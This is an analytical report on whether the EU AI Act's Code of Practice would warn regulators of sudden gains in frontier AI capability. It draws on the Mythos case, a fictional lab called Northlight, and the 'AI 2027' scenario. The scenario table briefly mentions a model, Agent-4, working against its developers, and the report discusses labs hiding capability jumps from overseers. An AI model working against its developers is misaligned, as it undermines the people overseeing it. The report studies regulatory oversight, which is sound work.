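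The available reporting suggests that no one told the Commission in advance, though this is unclear. European officials had to assess the risk and reassure the public without enough reliable information, according to a Politico report summarised in Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026). National governments were discussing the American warning with one another, and the Commission was consulting internally. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at the University of Leuven, told Politico he expected Europeans to get the most important information late and wondered whether they would ever see the algorithms.

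The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026) reports that the labs said they had quickly told the US government and had since discussed with its officials what to make public. One of them may also have told the AI Office in confidence, and outsiders might not know. If so, Politico's account would mean that the information had not reached the officials who needed it.

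The delay could do harm even if nobody can exploit the weaknesses yet. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If a European ministry uses a weak system for another month, an adversary may eventually be able to read everything the ministry sent in that month.

Knowing which systems are affected would also help officials decide what to replace first. On 3 December the Commission kept its 2030 target for protecting critical infrastructure, according to Gaveas (2026), in *Κομισιόν*. The labs are aiming for mid-2027 for their own systems. The Commission's later date may be reasonable, since replacing encryption takes much longer in power grids and hospitals than in one company. But without technical details, European officials cannot easily tell whether the encryption in some of that infrastructure should be replaced sooner.

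### Did the labs have to tell Brussels?

A lab probably does not have to tell the AI Office about a mathematical discovery made by an unreleased model, or at least not yet. The discovery is not a serious incident unless it leads to harm, and an unreleased model does not normally need a Model Report. The best argument for a duty to report would rest on the lab's Framework, because a model that can weaken widely used encryption may have passed a risk tier for cyber offence, or changed the risks enough for the lab to reassess its Framework. The AI Office would then receive any resulting update, but the update might not describe the discovery.

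OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, which California did not require it to report. The AI Office can therefore know more than American officials when European law clearly requires a report. When labs are free to choose whom to tell, they have good reasons to go to their own government.

There is a case for telling one government first, because every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and the US standards agency wrote the post-quantum standards that much of the world is adopting. This could justify a short delay before telling the EU. But the US was willing to brief Britain, and the 2007 agreement on classified information gave it a way to brief the EU as well.

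Since August, the AI Office could have used its formal powers to ask the labs what they had found instead of waiting for them to volunteer it, though the labs might have disputed whether the Act covered questions about unreleased models. The Brussels Times notes that the labs' recent success in mathematics had already raised fears about encryption, and that both companies had continued testing despite an earlier request to stop expanding their encryption research.

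If the labs release these models in the EU, they will have to give the AI Office a Model Report on each one. But if the US government has classified the details by then, the labs may have to redact the most important finding.

### Distrust between Brussels and Washington

Legal channels help little if governments do not want to use them. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, argues that distrust is hampering even nominally apolitical work on technology, although EU and US AI policies have been converging. He attributes the change in European attitudes largely to the White House's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026.

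AI has become part of that dispute. In June, Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) reported on fears of American control over a technology that other countries depend on. In November, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) described European reluctance about a US plan for cooperation. President Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax", and his administration opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation.

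The US government might welcome a warning about Northlight but object if the AI Office sent an American company's secrets to Canada or Japan. Northlight might object to either disclosure. If its managers expected the N5 forecast to reach Washington, they might fear that the government would restrict exports of the model or take control of the project, which would give them another reason to keep the forecast vague.

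That concern is weaker for labs that already tell Washington more than they tell Brussels. For those labs, sharing would instead let officials compare the two accounts. If Northlight told the AI Office that N5 would probably reach the tier in December but told CAISI to expect it in March, neither agency would notice the discrepancy unless the two talked.

### The push for an international body

The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections has encouraged EU leaders to try again for a global agreement. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Uuk, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss AI governance with Congress but said it would take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She argues that incidents like the Hugging Face breach often cross borders and are likely to recur.

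A friendlier Congress could require labs to report to a federal agency, as the FRONTIER Act would. But an agreement to exchange those reports with the AI Office would normally need the administration's cooperation, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. Some forecasters with short timelines expect AI to automate programming before then.

Other governments are considering bodies that could start without the US. Finland and Norway have launched an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which the EU has backed and 20 other countries have signed. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Canada was among 20 countries calling for stronger oversight at the UN in September, while the US rejected regulation.

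Canada has its own proposal, a Technology Stability Board. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed a safety organisation with other governments by September (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December he said that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney supports the idea, and the civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November asked them to back it too.

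The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. Central banks, finance ministries and regulators use that board to compare weaknesses in the financial system and agree on standards, but it cannot force them to follow those standards. A similar board for AI could spread warnings even if it had no power over labs.

Without the US, most of the board's members would have no leading lab to supervise and no legal right to a lab's confidential reports. The Commission would be the main exception, so the board's ability to give early warning would depend heavily on what the AI Office could share. Article 78(5) does not mention international bodies, but it allows exchanges with national regulators and permits a multilateral confidentiality arrangement. Canada, the UK, Japan and the EU could negotiate one now, before they agree on what the board should do.

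## Would the Code give early warning of a fast gain in capability?

The Code would probably alert the AI Office to a gain in capability that a lab saw coming a year ahead. It would be much less likely to reveal a sudden jump inside one lab, because most of the required documents arrive only when the lab releases a model. Anthropic's Mythos provided a partial test in 2026. As far as outsiders can tell, the AI Office learned how capable the model was at about the same time as the public.

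### What a warning needs

The Code would give early warning only if four conditions held. A document that the lab must send would have to contain a sign of the gain, and it would have to arrive in time. Someone at the AI Office would then have to recognise the sign, and someone would have to be able to act on it. Even if each condition had an 80% chance of holding once the previous ones had held, all four would hold only about 41% of the time.

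Besides restricting a model, officials could warn hospitals to fix their software, ask governments for emergency money, or press the lab for better safeguards. These steps need less legal authority than a ban and much less time.

### Which signals would come first?

The table ranks the Code's main signals by how soon and how clearly they could show that capabilities were about to rise quickly.

| Rank | Signal | Earliest arrival | What it could show | Main weakness |
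|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dated estimates for passing risk tiers | Before the model exists | When the lab expects a jump | The range can be very wide, and AI research may have no tier |
| 2 | Use of models in AI research | On release | Whether AI is already speeding up the lab | No required unit of measurement |
| 3 | Six-month plans | On release | What the lab will try next | Only a high-level description |
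| 4 | Incident reports | Days after the lab notices the harm | What an unreleased model can do in the real world | Nothing arrives unless something goes wrong |
| 5 | Changes to the risk landscape | On release | A technique that could speed up progress | Hard to turn into a date |

The dated estimates rank first because labs can make them before the model exists and must keep them current. Measure 3.5, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, also requires labs to use their best efforts to collect information for these estimates once a model is on the market.

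A change in a lab's forecast dates would reveal more than the dates themselves. Suppose the fictional lab Northlight tells the AI Office in October 2026 that it has an even chance of passing its highest AI research tier by December 2027. In February 2027 it moves that date up to July 2027. The expected wait has fallen from 14 months to five, although only four months have passed. An official could see that something had changed without understanding the research.

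The entries on AI research and future plans arrive later, but they can give advance notice of the next model. If N4's report shows that AI agents run a fast-growing share of Northlight's experiments, officials have reason to expect a bigger gain in capability from N4 to N5.

### How far behind would Brussels be?

Suppose capability on some measure doubles every *d* months, and the lab's best internal model is *m* months ahead of its best released one. If the AI Office knows only about released models, it underestimates the lab's capability by a factor of 2^(m/d). With a lead of six months and a doubling time of four months, that factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

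Recent estimates give a smaller error. METR found an average lead of about two months in early 2026. In January 2026, it also estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete had doubled roughly every four months since 2023. At that rate, a two-month lead gives an error of a factor of 1.4. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, which implies a doubling time of 4.6 months and almost the same error.

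| Lag between the lab's best model and what Brussels knows | Error if capability doubles every 4 months | Error if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (METR's average for early 2026) | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 months (the same lead plus a three-month wait for access) | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 6 months (the example above) | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| 9 months (the top of Kokotajlo's 2025 range) | 4.8 | 22.6 |

Handling time adds to the lag. If the full Model Report arrives 15 business days after release and officials take a month to study it, a two-month lag becomes about 3.7 months, and the error rises from 1.4 to 1.9.

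An error of this size is manageable while progress is steady. If a Model Report shows that N4 can complete ten-hour tasks, officials can assume that Northlight's best internal model can complete tasks of about 14 hours. But the error grows quickly if progress speeds up. Suppose the doubling time inside Northlight suddenly drops from four months to one. After two months, capability has risen fourfold, while an official relying on the old trend expects a 1.4-fold rise. After six months, it has risen 64-fold and the official expects a 2.8-fold rise, so the estimate is too low by a factor of about 23.

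The lag may also grow just as progress speeds up, because a lab whose best model is accelerating its research has a reason to spend computing power on that research rather than on serving customers. METR's two-month average comes from a period when competition pushed labs to release quickly, so it may not hold once one lab has pulled ahead.

### "AI 2027" under the Code

The scenario "AI 2027" follows OpenBrain, a fictional American lab that keeps its best models to itself for most of the decisive year. The AI Futures Project published it before the Code was final, so the plot does not reflect these rules. The table assumes that OpenBrain has signed the Code and sells its released models in the EU. The last column adds the obligations OpenBrain would have if internal use counted as placing a model on the market.

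| Date | What happens in the scenario | Due if the Act does not cover internal models | Added if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-0 is public; OpenBrain develops Agent-1 to help with AI research | Framework; notification for Agent-1; Model Report on Agent-0 if its release came after the duties began | Model Report on Agent-1 once staff rely on it |
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain releases Agent-1, having used it to speed up its algorithmic progress by 50% | Model Report on Agent-1 | Nothing |
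| Late 2026 | It releases Agent-1-mini, a cheaper version | Model Report on Agent-1-mini, with six-month plans | Nothing |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress; OpenBrain does not release it | Notification, if OpenBrain still means to release it | Model Report on Agent-2 |
| February | Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights | Incident report within five days, on the Code's wording | The same report, with a firmer legal basis |
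| March | Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder | Framework update, if OpenBrain revises its estimates | Model Report on Agent-3 |
| April to June | OpenBrain tries to align Agent-3 and briefs the White House; AI does most of the research | Nothing fixed | Updates on Agent-3 if it changes materially |
| July | OpenBrain announces AGI and releases Agent-3-mini | Model Report on Agent-3-mini | Nothing |
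| August | The White House worries about an arms race with China | Rest of the July report, if OpenBrain sent an interim one | Nothing |
| September | Agent-4 surpasses human AI researchers and shows signs of working against its developers | Framework update, if OpenBrain reassesses it | Model Report on Agent-4 |
| October | A whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4 to the press | | |

If the Act does not cover internal models, three documents could still alert EU officials before July 2027. The report on Agent-1-mini would have to describe how OpenBrain's more advanced models might differ from its current ones, so it should contain at least a hint of Agent-2. The theft of Agent-2's weights would trigger an incident report. OpenBrain might object that its model was the target of the incident, not the cause, but officials would learn from a frank report by early March that the lab had an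 unreleased model valuable enough to steal.

The most valuable document would be OpenBrain's yearly Framework reassessment, though its timing would be partly luck. Agent-1 came out in early 2026, so the reassessment would be due in early 2027, just as Agent-2 was speeding up OpenBrain's research. The new estimate would have to start from the highest tier that any of OpenBrain's existing models had reached, so an honest estimate would reveal Agent-2's capabilities about eight months before the leak. But if OpenBrain had no tier for AI research, the estimate might reveal only that Agent-2 was good at hacking.

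If the Act does cover internal models, the AI Office should receive a full report on Agent-2 in January, nine months before the leak, and one on Agent-3 in March. This is less likely because OpenBrain limits knowledge of Agent-2's full abilities to a small group. If nobody in that group works in Europe, the best argument for covering internal models fails. The Commission would then have to argue that Agent-2 and Agent-3 were essential to products OpenBrain sold in the EU, which would be easiest after July, when Agent-3-mini was on sale.

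Just before the leak, officials who had seen only the reports on released models would know that OpenBrain had automated programming, but OpenBrain had announced that publicly. The officials would also have test results and a general description of what came next, but probably not the evidence against Agent-4. Even a report on Agent-4 might not contain that evidence if OpenBrain's researchers found it after they started using the model. OpenBrain would then have no fixed deadline for updating the report, and newspapers could easily publish the evidence first.

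In the original story, America's allies are furious to discover after the leak that they have been shown only obsolete models. The Code would improve on that if OpenBrain complied in good faith. But it would leave little time to act on the July report. The five-month case described earlier would end in December 2027, the scenario's forecast date for superintelligence.

OpenBrain is also more secretive than real labs have been. It goes well over a year without releasing a better flagship model, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI release new ones every few months. The closest real parallel to Agent-2 is Mythos, which Anthropic also withheld from general release because of its dangers.

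### What happened with Mythos

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, according to the post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*. Some outside companies had it for several weeks before Anthropic announced it on 7 April. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

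| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 42 |
| 13 April | The UK's AI Security Institute publishes its tests | 48 |
| 17 April | The Commission confirms talks with Anthropic | 52 |
| 6 May | The AI Office's director says the talks have not produced access | 71 |
| 1 June | News breaks that ENISA will get access | 97 |
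| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin | 159 |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 | 198 |

A regulator watching for fast progress could have seen clear signs of a jump in the public documents from the first day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. According to extracts in the post, the company also found that gains relevant to automated research were above the previous trend. It attributed them to causes other than AI speeding up its research, and concluded that Mythos had not crossed its danger threshold of compressing two years of progress into one. But it was less confident of this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

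The AI Office may have known about Mythos before Anthropic announced it on 7 April, since the two had held regular technical meetings under the Code since August 2025, according to ICTbusiness' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos*. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that, a week after the announcement, neither side would say whether those meetings had covered Mythos or whether the Office had access to it. Germany's cybersecurity agency was talking to Anthropic but could not test the model.

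Anthropic then briefed the Commission on "technical details around the cyber capabilities and risks" of Mythos, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Commission spokesperson Regnier read the Code broadly, arguing that signatories must deal with risks from "a service that may or may not be offered in Europe" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*).

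On 6 May, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that Mythos's "leaping capabilities in cyber" reflected large increases in its other capabilities, and that other models would soon follow, IAPP reported. She was right about both. Yet public discussion in Brussels remained almost entirely about hacking, and the passage about AI research seems to have attracted little attention there.

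Access took much longer. By mid-May the Commission had held four or five meetings with the company, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic then agreed to let ENISA join Project Glasswing. Before the two sides settled the terms, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals. ENISA was left without access, while some early testers, such as the American firms Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). The US government lifted the restriction on 30 June.

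ENISA's eventual access to Mythos 5 covered only defensive uses and did not include the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By contrast, ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Both companies had signed the Code, so the difference came from their decisions and Washington's, not from the Code.

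Anthropic could argue that it did not owe the AI Office a Model Report for the preview because it had not placed the preview on the EU market. That argument does not work for Fable 5, which Anthropic released widely in June and which Techzine describes as the same model as Mythos 5 with more restrictions. If Europeans could buy Fable 5, a Model Report was due by the day it went on sale. The report should also have covered what the model could do without its safeguards. The AI Office may therefore have had detailed evidence about Mythos 5 three months before ENISA could test it, but nothing public shows whether it did.

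The British government moved far faster. Its institute published test results within six days of the announcement, and ministers wrote to business leaders about the danger two days later (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*). Britain had no legal power over Anthropic, but it had early access, people who could run the tests, and a quick way for those people to reach ministers. Farrell wants the EU to do the same by connecting the AI Office's experts directly to the offices of von der Leyen and Virkkunen.

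### The Scientific Panel's alerts

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the Scientific Panel can formally warn the AI Office by sending a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. The alert must give its reasons, the relevant facts and a point of contact at the provider, according to ai-act-law.eu. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may then use its enforcement powers, but it does not have to.

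Alerts could make up for some of the Code's delays. The panel can base an alert on information it has gathered itself, so it would not need a lab's confidential report. It could have used the Mythos system card and the British test results, for example. But an alert has to concern a specific model. If the panel feared that AI research was speeding up everywhere but could not name a dangerous model, it would have to give ordinary advice.

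In July 2025 MLex reported that the Commission was relying on alerts from the scientific panel to investigate possible violations during the year before its enforcement powers began. The Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for ten months of that year. Mythos appeared eight weeks before the appointment. The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By early December the Commission had announced no alert, but Article 90 does not require it to publish them, so the panel may have sent one.

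### The November stocktaking

The AI Office has started to track the speed of progress, as the stocktaking it presented to the Advisory Forum on 16 November 2026 shows. The AI Board also received a technological stocktaking two days later. Uuk lists the topics of the first presentation, including the automation of AI research, but not its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Office drew on Frameworks and Model Reports or only on published research.

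Either way, officials are looking for the right thing. If the Board's version also covered automated research, national governments could notice a change from one stocktaking to the next.

However, the Board does not expect to meet again until early March, three and a half months later. If capability doubles every four months, it will have risen by about 80% by then. In "AI 2027", the same interval would include Agent-2's deployment, its theft and possibly the first version of Agent-3.

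### Would it come in time?

Supporters of the Code can make a good case that it would give early warning. It is unusual in requiring labs to tell a regulator when they expect to have more dangerous models, and several leading labs, which are close rivals, have signed it. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that an Anthropic employee told the European Parliament in July that competitors would have similar cyber capabilities within months. If a gain at one lab usually appears soon afterwards at others, one candid Framework might be enough to warn the AI Office about the whole industry.

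The Office would also be better prepared than it was for Mythos. It now has legal powers and an expert panel. ENISA and the European Commission's research centre are due to finish a secure platform for testing models by the end of 2026, and the Commission plans an EU evaluation capacity for 2027. Even a vague warning could help if it led officials to ask more questions or prepare hospitals and power companies for attacks.

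The first argument against is that labs may not know enough to give a warning. According to the post on Mythos, Anthropic conceded in its risk update that when it first used the model internally, it had not understood how much risk the model posed. It could not have warned Brussels in February of a risk it understood only later. Forecasts work for gains that labs expect, but a new training method could produce a gain that surprises both the lab and the regulator.

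Labs also face no deadline that would make them report an unexpected gain in capability promptly. Anthropic's policy at the time required a public discussion of certain risky internal models within 30 days, but the 30 days began only when the company determined that a model qualified, and the policy set no date for that decision. The Code gives labs similar discretion over reassessing their Frameworks and has no equivalent 30-day limit.

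Mythos was also a fairly easy case, because Anthropic had signed the Code, announced the model itself and published a long account of its abilities. European politicians were demanding access within weeks. Even so, the Commission could not confirm that an EU agency was testing a version of the model until 198 days after its first internal use. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complained that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private American lab. A company that wanted to hide a jump in capability would give officials far less information.

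The supporter's case is stronger, and the objections weaker, if the gain is gradual rather than sudden. Suppose the AI Office needs five months to restrict a model. If a Framework forecasts a jump in capability a year ahead, officials have seven months to spare. If they first learn of the jump from a Model Report two months after the lab starts using the model, the restriction comes seven months after that use began. They could issue a public warning much sooner, but not before they learn of the jump. Early warning therefore depends on the dates in the labs' Frameworks, and the public does not know whether any lab has given the AI Office dates precise enough to use.
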